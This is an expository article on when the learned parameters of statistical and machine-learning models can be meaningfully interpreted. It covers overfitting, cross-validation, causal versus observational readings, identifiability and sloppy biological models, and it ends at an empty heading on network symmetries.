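# Interpretability of Learned Parameters in Machine-Learning Models

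## Parameters, training and held-out data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match a body of data. A model may have two parameters or, in the largest neural networks, hundreds of billions or more. People often want to interpret the parameters as well as use the model's predictions. For instance, they may want to say that one coefficient measures how far a drug lowers blood pressure, or that a certain block of weights adds two digits together. Interpretability of learned parameters is the study of when such interpretations are justified.

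Such an interpretation of a parameter can be a claim about the data-generating process, meaning whatever produced the data, including causes that the model leaves out. It can also be a claim about how the trained model gets from input to output. The second claim can easily be true when the first is false, because a network may compute by a rule that has no counterpart in the data-generating process. An analyst may then understand the rule perfectly and still learn nothing from it about how the data arose.

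### A model with two parameters

The usual notation for a model is f(x; θ). Here x is the input, which changes from case to case, and θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together, which stay fixed once training ends. Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, work through a small example with six flats near Beihang University in Beijing. The input is floor area in square metres, and the quantity to predict is monthly rent in yuan. The smallest flat has 45 square metres and rents for 4,300 yuan; the largest has 78 and rents for 6,600. The model is a straight line,

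f(x; θ) = wx + b,

so θ consists of the slope w and the intercept b.

Comparing one choice of θ with another requires a measure of how badly the model fits, and this measure is the loss. For numerical targets the common choice is the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/M) Σ (f(xₘ; θ) − yₘ)²,

where M is the number of examples and yₘ the true value for example m. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, and it punishes large misses more heavily. Training is then the search for the θ with the lowest loss. A straight line needs no actual searching, because calculus gives the answer as a formula. Take each flat's deviation from the average area (59 square metres) and from the average rent (5,100 yuan). The slope is the sum of the products of these deviations divided by the sum of the squared area deviations, here 72,000/872, or 82.6. The best line also has to pass through the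 point for the average flat, which fixes b at 228.4. The square root of the mean squared error is then about 407 yuan. Guessing 5,100 yuan for every flat would give 1,075.

Squared error also has a justification in probability. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) shows that if the true relationship is a linear function of the inputs plus independent, normally distributed noise, the θ with the lowest squared error is the one that makes the observed data most probable. Under that assumption, w has an obvious meaning because it estimates the slope of the true relationship, but the formula gives a w even when the assumption is false.

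Wang and Ji write that each additional square metre increases the monthly rent by about 82.6 yuan. This interpretation of their slope goes further than the arithmetic, which only gives the line closest to six points.

### A network with one hidden layer

A neural network is also a function f(x; θ), with more steps between input and output. Ye gives the simplest version, which has one hidden layer:

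f(x; θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each term of the sum belongs to one hidden unit. Unit j multiplies the inputs by its weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias) and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the result. The network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, weighted by aⱼ. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the a's, w's and b's. The designer fixes everything else beforehand, including the number of units, their connections and σ, and this is called the architecture. Many authors collect the weights into two matrices, omit the biases and write the network as f(x; θ) = W⁽²⁾σ(W⁽¹⁾x), as in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024).

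A network's weights are the same for every input, whereas an activation is a value the network computes for one particular input. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) distinguishes the preactivation, a unit's value before ReLU, from the postactivation, its value afterwards. "Activation" on its own usually means the postactivation.

A network from Ye's book is small enough to run by hand. It has one input and three hidden units:

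f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

Between 0 and 1 the output rises linearly from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½, then falls linearly back to 0. At x = 0.25 only the first unit has a positive activation, 0.25, and the output is 0.5. At x = 0.75 the three activations are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The same weights therefore produce the same output with different units active. The rise and fall depends on ReLU, because without it the output would be 2x − 4x + 2 + 2x − 2, which is zero for every x. In general, a network whose activation functions are all linear is equivalent to a single linear function, however many layers it has.

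The parameters of this network are easy to interpret. The bias of −½ puts the peak at x = ½, and the output weight of −4 changes the slope there from 2 to −2. Ye chose the numbers to have these effects, but nobody chooses the weights of a trained network in this way.

No formula gives the best weights for a network in general, so training proceeds by gradient descent. It starts from random values of θ and computes the gradient of the loss, which collects the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. Then it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

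θ ← θ − α∇L(θ),

where α sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats until the loss stops falling appreciably. Wang and Ji note that such methods do not always find the lowest possible loss, though what they find is often good enough to use. The only thing that moves a parameter, at any step, is the effect of a small change in it on the loss.

### Overfitting

A model with enough parameters can easily reach a low training loss and still predict new data poorly. Wang and Ji show this with ten points that they generate from a sine wave plus random noise. They fit polynomials of increasing degree, each degree adding one coefficient. The degree 1 polynomial is a straight line and misses the wave. Degree 3 follows it well. Degree 9 has ten coefficients for ten points, so the curve passes through every point exactly and its training error is zero. Between the points it swings far from the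 wave, so its error on new points is very large. A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training sample along with the pattern, and so predicts new cases much worse than it fits the old ones.

The coefficient on x also changes with the polynomial's degree, from −0.26 in the straight line to 1.95 at degree 3 and 78.45 at degree 9. Some of this change is harmless, because a coefficient's role depends on which other terms are in the polynomial. But the coefficient also changes when Wang and Ji keep the degree at 9 and add to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (LASSO). A mild penalty lowers it from 78.45 to 1.90 and gives a smooth curve close to the wave, while a very heavy penalty lowers it to 0.00. The ten data points are the same throughout, so the coefficient depends heavily on a setting that the analyst picked. With 100 points instead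 of ten, the ninth-degree polynomial follows the wave closely without any penalty.

A model can fit its training data exactly and still predict new data. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) describes a regime in which a regression does this. Poor performance on new data defines overfitting, so an analyst needs new data to detect it.

### Held-out data and cross-validation

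The simplest way to get new data is to set some aside. The analyst splits the examples at random, trains on one part, and uses the other part, the held-out data, only to measure the trained model's loss. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, define the target of such a measurement precisely. Write θ̂ for the fitted parameters and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The out-of-sample error is

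E[ℓ(f(x_new; θ̂), y_new)],

the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the training data. The average loss on held-out examples estimates this quantity because those examples are themselves fresh draws from that distribution.

Held-out data test a model only on the distribution they come from. Wang and Ji use their line to price a flat of 20 square metres at about 1,880 yuan, but the smallest of their six flats is 45 square metres, so holding out any of the six could not test that prediction.

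Analysts also use data outside the training set to choose between models, for example to pick the degree of a polynomial. Data used this way is usually called a validation set. The chosen degree has the lowest validation error partly by luck, so that error tends to be slightly lower than the model's error on new data. An unbiased estimate requires further data that played no part in the choice.

Developers also use held-out loss to track the largest language models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* uses log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a held-out body of text. On OpenAI's own code, the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than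 45%.

When data are scarce, setting a large part aside is wasteful. K-fold cross-validation lets every example serve in both roles. The analyst divides the data at random into K equal parts, or folds, holds out the first, trains on the others and records the loss on each held-out example. The same steps follow for every other fold, and the average of all the recorded losses is the cross-validation estimate. Ten folds is a common choice. With as many folds as examples, the method becomes leave-one-out cross-validation, which is easy to carry out on the six flats:

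| Flat left out (m²) | Slope from the other five | Predicted rent | Actual rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 92.0 | 3,715 | 4,300 |
| 48 | 88.2 | 4,056 | 4,500 |
| 52 | 75.1 | 4,729 | 3,800 |
| 60 | 83.0 | 5,240 | 4,900 |
| 71 | 74.1 | 5,888 | 6,500 |
| 78 | 86.1 | 6,764 | 6,600 |

The root mean squared error is now 566 yuan, compared with 407 yuan when the line was fitted to all six flats. The higher figure is a fairer guide to the method's likely error on a seventh flat.

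The cross-validation error of 566 comes from the six lines in the table, none of which is the line with slope 82.6 that a landlord would actually use. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, define the target of cross-validation as the expected loss on a held-out example when the model trains on m other examples, averaged over possible training samples. For the flats, m is five. Bates and colleagues had already proved a sharper result for linear models with normally distributed noise and a least-squares fit. Given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the particular line fitted to the data. An unusually bad line therefore gets, on average, the same score as an unusually good one. This means cross-validation measures the error of the fitting procedure, at roughly this sample size, more than the error of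 one θ̂. A single held-out set does measure the error of the individual model, provided nobody refits it afterwards.

Every example helps to train the models that predict the others, so the recorded losses are correlated. The usual formula for the standard error of the estimate ignores this correlation. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The variance of the estimate also depends on how the data are split. K-fold gives all examples equal weight in both training and evaluation, and O'Connell and Speiser prove that, to a first approximation, this makes its variance as small as possible for a given training size. Drawing a fresh random split each time does not have this property.

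### Observing and intervening

Suppose someone records the reading of a living-room thermometer and the room's true temperature every day for a year, then fits a line that predicts the temperature from the reading. The slope will be close to 1 and the error on held-out days will be tiny. But if someone warms the bulb between finger and thumb until the thermometer reads 30 degrees, the room will not get any warmer.

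Observing a variable means recording the value it happens to take, while intervening on it means setting it to a chosen value. Statisticians write E[Y | X = x] for the average of Y among cases in which X is x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] for the average that would result if someone set X to x in every case. When X is a thermometer's reading and Y is the temperature, the first average rises degree for degree with x, and the second does not change. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, make the general point with a case in which Y causes X and an analyst predicts Y from X. Any attempt to read the influence of X on Y from the model's coefficients, or from a measure of variable importance in a more complex model, must fail because X has no influence on Y.

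Wang and Ji write that an extra square metre "increases" the rent, which describes the effect of an intervention, but their data are only observations of six flats, none of which was enlarged. The same distinction between observing and intervening applies inside a neural network, where intervening is easy. A researcher can record an activation as it occurs, or overwrite it with another value and see how the output changes.

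Researchers disagree about which parameters can be interpreted. Wang and Ji hold that the coefficients of traditional regressions typically have a clear physical or statistical meaning and can help explain how the data arose, whereas the weights of a neural network cannot. This distinction is hard to maintain even for regression. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) treats linear regression as the standard example of a model whose parameters need not correspond to any real quantity or mechanism, although a coefficient still has a clear meaning as a summary of how two variables vary together when the others stay constant. Bonvini and colleagues likewise regard least-squares coefficients as predictive relationships that need not correspond to any natural process. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), Allen, Gan and Zheng say that coefficients accurately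 show which variables matter only if the true relationship is at least roughly linear. They add that a random split into training and test data is the established way to check predictions, but that no check on interpretations is as widely accepted.

Training selects θ for low loss, and held-out data test the resulting predictions. Neither step requires anyone to say what a single number in θ stands for, which leaves open what would justify an interpretation of θ.

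## What makes a parameter interpretable

In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around the earth on a larger circle. The epicycle's radius is a parameter that astronomers chose to fit the planet's observed positions. A larger radius makes the model predict a larger backward loop in the planet's path across the sky. This is a true claim about the model, but the planet does not really travel around the circle that the radius describes. The model still predicted well, and Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, notes that sailors navigated by Ptolemaic astronomy until recently.

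The small circle's radius does carry information about the world under a different interpretation. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the ratio of the small circle's radius to the large circle's is close to the ratio of the earth's orbital radius to the planet's, because the earth's motion makes the planet appear to loop. Truth and falsity therefore belong to interpretations of a number, and the same number can have both a false interpretation and a true one.

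A claim about the world can also be true when the matching claim about the model is false. Suppose an engineer gives a hidden unit a starting weight of 9.8, so that it converts seconds of free fall into metres per second. Training leaves that weight unchanged but reduces the unit's output weight to zero. The 9.8 is still correct for objects falling near the earth's surface, but the network does not use it to predict anything. Something similar happens in practice with probes, which are simple models that researchers train to recover a physical quantity from a network's activations. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that a probe may find a quantity that the network never uses.

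### Prediction and explanation

Statisticians have long argued about how much we can learn about the world from a model that predicts well. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among statisticians. Members of the data modelling culture, whom Breiman put at 98% of statisticians, assume that a particular random process generated the data, such as a linear equation plus normally distributed noise. They estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases accurately. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers. His main criticism of the data modellers was that their conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

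Breiman still wanted to learn about nature, and he thought the best way was to study the most accurate model. In one example, he used data on 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, so predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. A logistic regression (a linear model adapted to yes-or-no outcomes) with 19 variables was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the outcome, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the forest's error rose. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most by this measure, and a forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

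The experiment is good evidence that the regression's coefficients were a poor guide to which variables predict death. But scrambling a variable measures only how much the forest relies on it. Variables 12 and 17 were also so highly correlated that either could replace the other, so the forest cannot show which of them affects survival, if either does. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring, raised a related problem in a reply to Breiman. He expected that whenever a variable is important in an accurate black box, someone could build an equally accurate one without it.

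David Cox objected in another reply that analysts often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data, such as how American cancer rates would change if medical X-rays were cut by 10%. He wanted models whose main parameters each have a clear meaning in the subject being studied. Breiman agreed that questions like the one about X-rays require scientific knowledge as well as data, but denied that every statistical problem needs a model of the underlying process.

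Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, regards both of Breiman's modeling cultures as styles of description. An analyst can at least consider a causal interpretation of a regression, whereas a black box describes only the analyst's own method of prediction. In both cases, observational data do not determine what an intervention would do unless the analyst adds causal assumptions.

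Shmueli gave the contrast a more formal statement. Suppose a theory relates a cause to an effect by a function F. An analyst has measurements X and Y of the cause and the effect, and fits a statistical model f to them. In explanatory modelling the goal is to make f match F, and the data are a means to that goal. In predictive modelling the goal is accurate values of Y for new cases, and f is the means. These goals can favour different models because the expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

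expected error = noise in Y + bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the true function and the average of the models that different training samples would produce. Variance is how much those models differ from one another. Explanation requires low bias, but a model can predict well as long as the sum of its squared bias and variance is low. A model with the wrong form can therefore predict better than one with the correct form.

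For example, let the true relationship be y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise with variance σ². A result that Shmueli reports implies that leaving out x₂ improves prediction whenever

σ² > β₂²S,

where S is the sum of squares of the part of x₂ that a regression on x₁ cannot predict. Take β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, with 50 observations of two predictors that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then S is 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5, and β₂²S is 0.855. This is less than 1, so the model without x₂ predicts better. Its slope on x₁, however, averages 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27, although raising x₁ by one unit while x₂ stays fixed raises y by only 1. The true model predicts better once there are at least 59 observations.

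A variable can also influence an outcome without improving a good model's predictions of it. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, a leading team tried adding information about actors and directors. The team thought this information explained some of the viewers' behaviour, but it did not improve the accuracy of their best models. Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate dimensions, and that researchers should report how a model performs on both.

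### Four conditions

If accuracy is not enough to justify interpreting a parameter, other requirements are needed, but researchers have not agreed on a list. Ghiringhelli (2021), in *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences*, calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have not settled which questions are fundamental or what to measure. Still, most of the debate between the two sides concerns four conditions.

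The parameter's value must not be arbitrary. If a very different value would have worked equally well, the reported value reflects chance or the software's settings more than the thing under study. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. A weight from one of these solutions is poor evidence about the process that generated the data. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value uniquely. A claim about the model itself is less demanding in this respect, because anyone can look up a finished network's weights. The claim can hold even if another training run would have produced different weights, as long as the description of what these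 weights do is not arbitrary.

The parameter also has to refer to something outside the fitting procedure. Training selects every parameter for its effect on the loss, so that description does not distinguish one parameter from another. In Wang and Ji's ninth-degree polynomial, for instance, the coefficient on x reflects the chosen penalty as well as the data. If the parameter is used to make a claim about the world, it must correspond to a quantity in the data-generating process, such as the strength of gravity. If the claim is about the model, the parameter must have a role that someone can describe without mentioning the loss, such as detecting edges.

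An interpretation must also correctly predict what happens when something changes. To test a claim about the model, a researcher can change the parameter and see whether the output changes as predicted. Testing a claim about the world requires changing the thing the parameter refers to, or the quantities it connects, because changing the parameter affects only the model. Without this condition, the slope that relates a room's temperature to a thermometer's reading would count as the effect of the reading on the room. Pearl arranges questions on a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had been different) at the top. Information from one rung cannot answer questions on a higher one, so observations alone cannot show that a claim about the world meets this condition.

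Finally, the parameter has to keep its meaning in new settings. Cross-validation cannot test this, because it assumes that the held-out data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, calls this assumption "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings". Scientists trust a result when it holds in different situations, which in neuroscience can mean different experiments, recording devices or even species. A parameter's value may change between settings while its meaning stays the same. For example, rent per extra square metre could be 80 yuan in one city and 40 in another. An interpretation that holds in only one setting can still be true, but the setting has to be stated.

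Not every interpretation needs all four conditions. A slope must meet the condition about changes if someone uses it to choose a policy, but not if they use it only to summarise a data set.

### Five parameters

The table applies the conditions to five parameters, each with an interpretation that someone might plausibly give it.

| Parameter and interpretation | Determined? | Refers to something outside the fitting? | Predicts the effects of changes? | Keeps its meaning? |
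|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's G, as the strength of gravity | Yes, in given units | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever Newton's law is accurate |
| Slope of rent on floor area, as the effect of enlarging a flat | Roughly | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| First-layer filter, as an edge detector | Yes, as a pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration constant, as a physical quantity | Usually | Often unclear | In the model only | Often not |
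| One weight in a language model, as a stored fact | No | No | Rarely | No |

Newton's law gives the force between two masses a distance r apart as F = Gm₁m₂/r². In standard units G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, which is the force in newtons between two one-kilogram masses a metre apart. The number depends on the units, but anyone can convert it. Experimenters cannot change G to see what happens, but they can change the masses and the distance, and the same constant keeps giving the right force. Ghiringhelli notes, however, that classical gravitation is accurate only within a certain domain, outside which physicists need general relativity. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a formula-finding program that analyses gravitational data and returns Newton's law with a small extra term, α/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could not have told from the fit alone whether α was a fault in the program or a sign that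 the law was incomplete.

Six flats give only a rough estimate of the slope of rent on floor area, since leaving out one flat can change it noticeably. More flats would make the estimate more precise, but the slope could still differ from the effect of enlarging a flat, because larger flats may also be newer or closer to a station. Shmueli suspects that social scientists almost always test causal theories with this kind of model and rely on the theory to justify a causal interpretation. Shmueli describes a study of 461 eBay coin auctions that concluded that longer auctions raise the final price. The study deliberately left out the number of bidders, because the bidders' own choices determine it. Even when the slope is estimated precisely, its causal interpretation depends on such decisions being right.

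The first layer of a vision network often consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. On an evenly lit patch the sum is 0. On a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges, and the arithmetic is the same for every image. This interpretation requires looking at all the weights together, since a single weight of 1 could be part of a filter that does something else. The filter is also easier to interpret because its inputs are pixels, whereas the inputs to a deeper layer are activations, which someone would have to interpret first. The weights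 of this filter alone don't establish whether the network relies on it to recognise cats, but an ablation could help to answer that.

A calibration constant is a number set to make an instrument or model agree with a reference. If an empty kitchen scale shows 20 grams, subtracting 20 corrects it, and the 20 describes a real property of that scale. Constants in scientific models can be harder to interpret. Simulations of particle collisions include parameters for hadronization, the process in which quarks and gluons form particles such as protons, and Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists cannot derive these parameters from first principles. Such a constant may compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulation. Correcting one of those errors then changes the constant's best value, although nothing in nature has changed. Researchers may therefore be able to predict how the constant affects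 the simulation without knowing whether it describes anything real.

A single weight in a language model multiplies one activation and passes the result to another unit. This description is correct, but it applies equally to billions of other weights. A more interesting interpretation, such as that the weight stores the capital of France, is likely to fail every condition. Retraining from a different random start would put an unrelated number in the same position. The units that the weight connects have no meaning fixed in advance, and a small change to the weight will typically alter many outputs very slightly. Gambhir and colleagues compare large networks to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output nobody can predict in practice even though its code is readable.

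### The dispute over the word

People who agree about all five cases can still disagree about which parameters to call interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect those workings with knowledge of the subject. By their definition, interpretability depends mainly on a model's form. They hold that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, because in both cases the force is proportional to G and closed orbits are possible. They allow that special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler.

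This view is right that someone can understand what a parameter does in a model without knowing its true value. But it fits neural networks less well, because a network has the same form before and after training, and only the values of its weights make a filter detect edges instead of responding to nothing in particular. Most of what can be interpreted in a network is therefore in the special values that Gambhir and colleagues treat as exceptions.

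Cook (2026), in *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics*, by contrast, requires the parts and parameters of an interpretable model to have a meaning in the system it represents, beyond their place in the model's own structure. A network trained on nuclear binding energies fails this standard because its parameters neither correspond to physical constants nor encode physical processes. The standard rules out empty interpretations, such as the statement that a weight multiplies an activation, but it also excludes some models that people understand completely. Gambhir and colleagues would presumably call a cubic polynomial fitted to the same binding energies interpretable, since anyone can follow the arithmetic, but Cook would do so only if the coefficients meant something in nuclear physics.

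The two works also differ over image filters. Cook considers edge detectors interpretable because edges have a clear meaning in image processing. Gambhir and colleagues use the features of image-filter layers as an example of something people can interpret but not explain, because physicists find it hard to relate them to physical quantities. Both positions are reasonable, because whether a parameter has a meaning in the system depends on what the analyst takes the system to be. An edge is a basic concept in image processing, but it is not a physical property of a galaxy.

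Pragmatists ask only that a model be useful. Kass objects to treating models as claims about how the data arose, because this puts an unrealistic burden of proof on anyone who uses them. Kass's example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, essays in support of the United States Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace fitted probability distributions to each man's use of 165 selected words. They knew that the distributions could not be exactly right, so they checked whether the result depended on a few words, on errors in the data or on correlations between words. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten papers and strongly for the other two. A model can therefore help to establish a fact about the world, such as who wrote these papers, even though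 people do not write by drawing words at random from a distribution.

The statistician Ying Nian Wu went further in an exchange of emails that Pearl published. Wu considered the models of Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein to be illusions learned from data, valuable for prediction, especially far from the data. Pearl replied that calling some models useful doesn't explain what makes one more useful than another. He thought it better to ask which questions a model can be used to answer and where the information in it came from. Wu accepted much of this, and agreed that the difference between predicting y from an observed x and predicting y after someone sets x is deeper and more precise than the difference between fitting data and understanding nature. Even a pragmatist therefore needs evidence about interventions to act on a parameter, because without it there is no reason to expect the action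 to work.

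## When data can determine a parameter

Formally, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of observable data. In symbols,

P(data | θ₁) = P(data | θ₂) only if θ₁ = θ₂.

With unlimited data, an analyst could learn the distribution exactly and work back from it to θ, provided that no other value of θ produces the same distribution. If two values produce the same distribution, an analyst cannot distinguish them with any amount of data. This includes held-out data, because both values make the same predictions and therefore have the same held-out loss.

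The model y = abx fails this test. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives y = 6x, but so does a = 1 with b = 6, or a = −2 with b = −3. The data determine the product ab but not a or b individually. Intervening on x does not help, since the output is 6x for every chosen x. But suppose the model describes a machine with two stages, where the first multiplies x by a and the second multiplies the result by b. Measuring the first stage's output would reveal a, and b could then be calculated from ab. Whether a parameter is identifiable therefore depends on what kind of data the analyst can collect.

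Economists face the same problem with supply and demand. Suppose buyers demand a quantity Q = 100 − 2P + Z at price P, where Z is their income above some baseline, and sellers supply Q = 10 + P. The market settles where the two quantities are equal. As Z goes from 0 to 30 to 60, the price goes from 30 to 40 to 50 and the quantity from 40 to 50 to 60. An analyst who sees only these prices and quantities cannot work out either slope. The three points lie on a line with slope 1, which happens to be the supply slope, but a supply slope of 3 would fit just as well if rising costs had also cut supply by another 20 units at each step. The example has no noise, so the difficulty is not a shortage of data.

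If income affects demand but not supply, the analyst can use buyers' incomes to find the supply slope. Changes in income shift the demand curve along a fixed supply curve, so the points trace out the supply slope. The data still do not determine the demand slope, because Q = 190 − 5P + 2Z passes through the same three points as the true demand equation. To find the demand slope, the analyst needs something that shifts only supply, such as the weather in a market for wheat. The assumption that weather does not affect demand has to come from knowledge of the market, because these data cannot test it.

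### Structural and practical identifiability

Structural identifiability concerns whether perfect data could determine a parameter's value. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, call a parameter globally identifiable if, for almost any true value, no other value reproduces the model's noise-free output. It is locally identifiable if this holds only among values near the true one. In y = a²x, for example, a = 3 and a = −3 give the same output, so a is locally but not globally identifiable. An analyst can check structural identifiability from the equations and the list of measured quantities, before collecting any data.

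Practical identifiability is about what a finite set of noisy measurements can determine. The Michaelis–Menten equation, which biochemists use for the speed y of a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, is a good example:

y = Vx/(K + x).

Here x is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme acts on, V is the maximum speed, and K is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half that speed. Both parameters are structurally identifiable. But suppose V = 10 and K = 100, and someone measures the speed only at x = 1, 2 and 3, with a typical error of 0.01. The true speeds are 0.099, 0.196 and 0.291. Doubling both parameters changes each speed by less than 0.005, which is too little to notice. At these low concentrations the curve is nearly a straight line with slope V/K, so the measurements determine the ratio but constrain each parameter only weakly.

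Analysts detect this problem with the profile likelihood. To profile K, they fix it at some value, refit the other parameters (here only V), and record how good the best fit is. They repeat this for other values of K and plot the results. When the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, they can measure the fit by dividing each prediction error by that standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The values of K for which this sum is within 3.84 of its minimum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

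Suppose the three measurements fall exactly on the true curve. The sum is then 66 at K = 1, 2.9 at K = 10 and zero at K = 100. Above K = 100, it never exceeds 0.05. The confidence interval therefore starts at about 8.6 and has no upper limit. Refitting V at each step is essential, because if the analyst kept V at 10, the fit would worsen quickly in both directions and K would seem to be known to within about 6%.

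The shape of a parameter's profile helps to diagnose the problem. According to *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, a completely flat profile means that the parameter is structurally unidentifiable, while a profile that is flat on one side means that it is practically unidentifiable and that more data might help. In y = abx, the profile of a is flat because b = 6/a gives the same fit for any a. The profile of K is flat on one side, and one more measurement, at x = 100, would narrow the interval to between about 90 and 113. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that many profiles are shallow rather than flat, so the analyst has to decide how shallow a profile must be to count as unidentifiable. *In silico modeling of directed differentiation of induced pluripotent stem cells* accepts any parameter with a finite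 confidence interval, which is a lenient standard because even an interval from one to a million meets it.

### Sloppy models

Biologists build much larger models out of equations like this one. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 of these models, which ranged from about ten parameters to more than 200. For each model, they calculated how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their published values in different directions, where a direction is a combination of parameter changes. In the enzyme example, they would call changing V/K a stiff direction because it worsens the fit quickly, and raising V and K together a sloppy one because it worsens the fit slowly.

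The analysis uses the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the logarithms of the parameters. Each eigenvector is a direction, and the uncertainty in that direction is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue. In all but one of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the uncertainty was more than 1,000 times greater in the sloppiest direction than in the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating the directions that mattered from the rest. Most directions mixed many parameters. Even with 100 measurements per parameter, each accurate to 10%, most of the models would have many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%.

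One of the models describes how certain rat cells respond to growth factors. Its creators had fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about the effects of interventions on the cells, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that someone would have to measure each of 24 parameters to within about 25% to make one of these predictions equally precise from direct measurements. If one of those parameters was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the prediction became nearly useless, even though every parameter was then better known than after the original fit. They concluded that modellers should focus on predictions instead of parameters.

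In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues disputed the idea that such parameters are practically unknowable. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the same 48-parameter model, varying the doses of growth factors and the amounts of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined only 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%, but five experiments chosen to complement one another determined all 48 parameters to that accuracy. Neither 20 experiments chosen for their individual merit nor 20 chosen at random could do this.

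Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on "Sloppy Models"*, replied that part of the improvement came from a much larger effective number of data points. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy Models"*, maintained that the parameters are "in principle knowable". Gutenkunst and colleagues had already accepted that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove the sloppiness, so the two sides disagreed mostly about whether anyone could realistically do enough of these experiments.

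Chis and colleagues later showed that sloppiness and unidentifiability are different properties. Sloppiness depends on the ratio between the uncertainties of the worst-known and best-known combinations of parameters. If the best is known to within 0.001% and the worst to within 10%, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 million and the model is very sloppy, yet every combination is known fairly well. Chis and colleagues analysed six sloppy models and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable. In one, a chain of reactions with 16 parameters, well-chosen simulated experiments reduced the average uncertainty to 4.7% and the largest to 10.5%, but the model remained sloppy. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) treats this distinction as settled. The original numbers are still valid, but they describe particular models combined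 with particular data and do not prove that biological parameters are unknowable.

### Symmetries in neural networks

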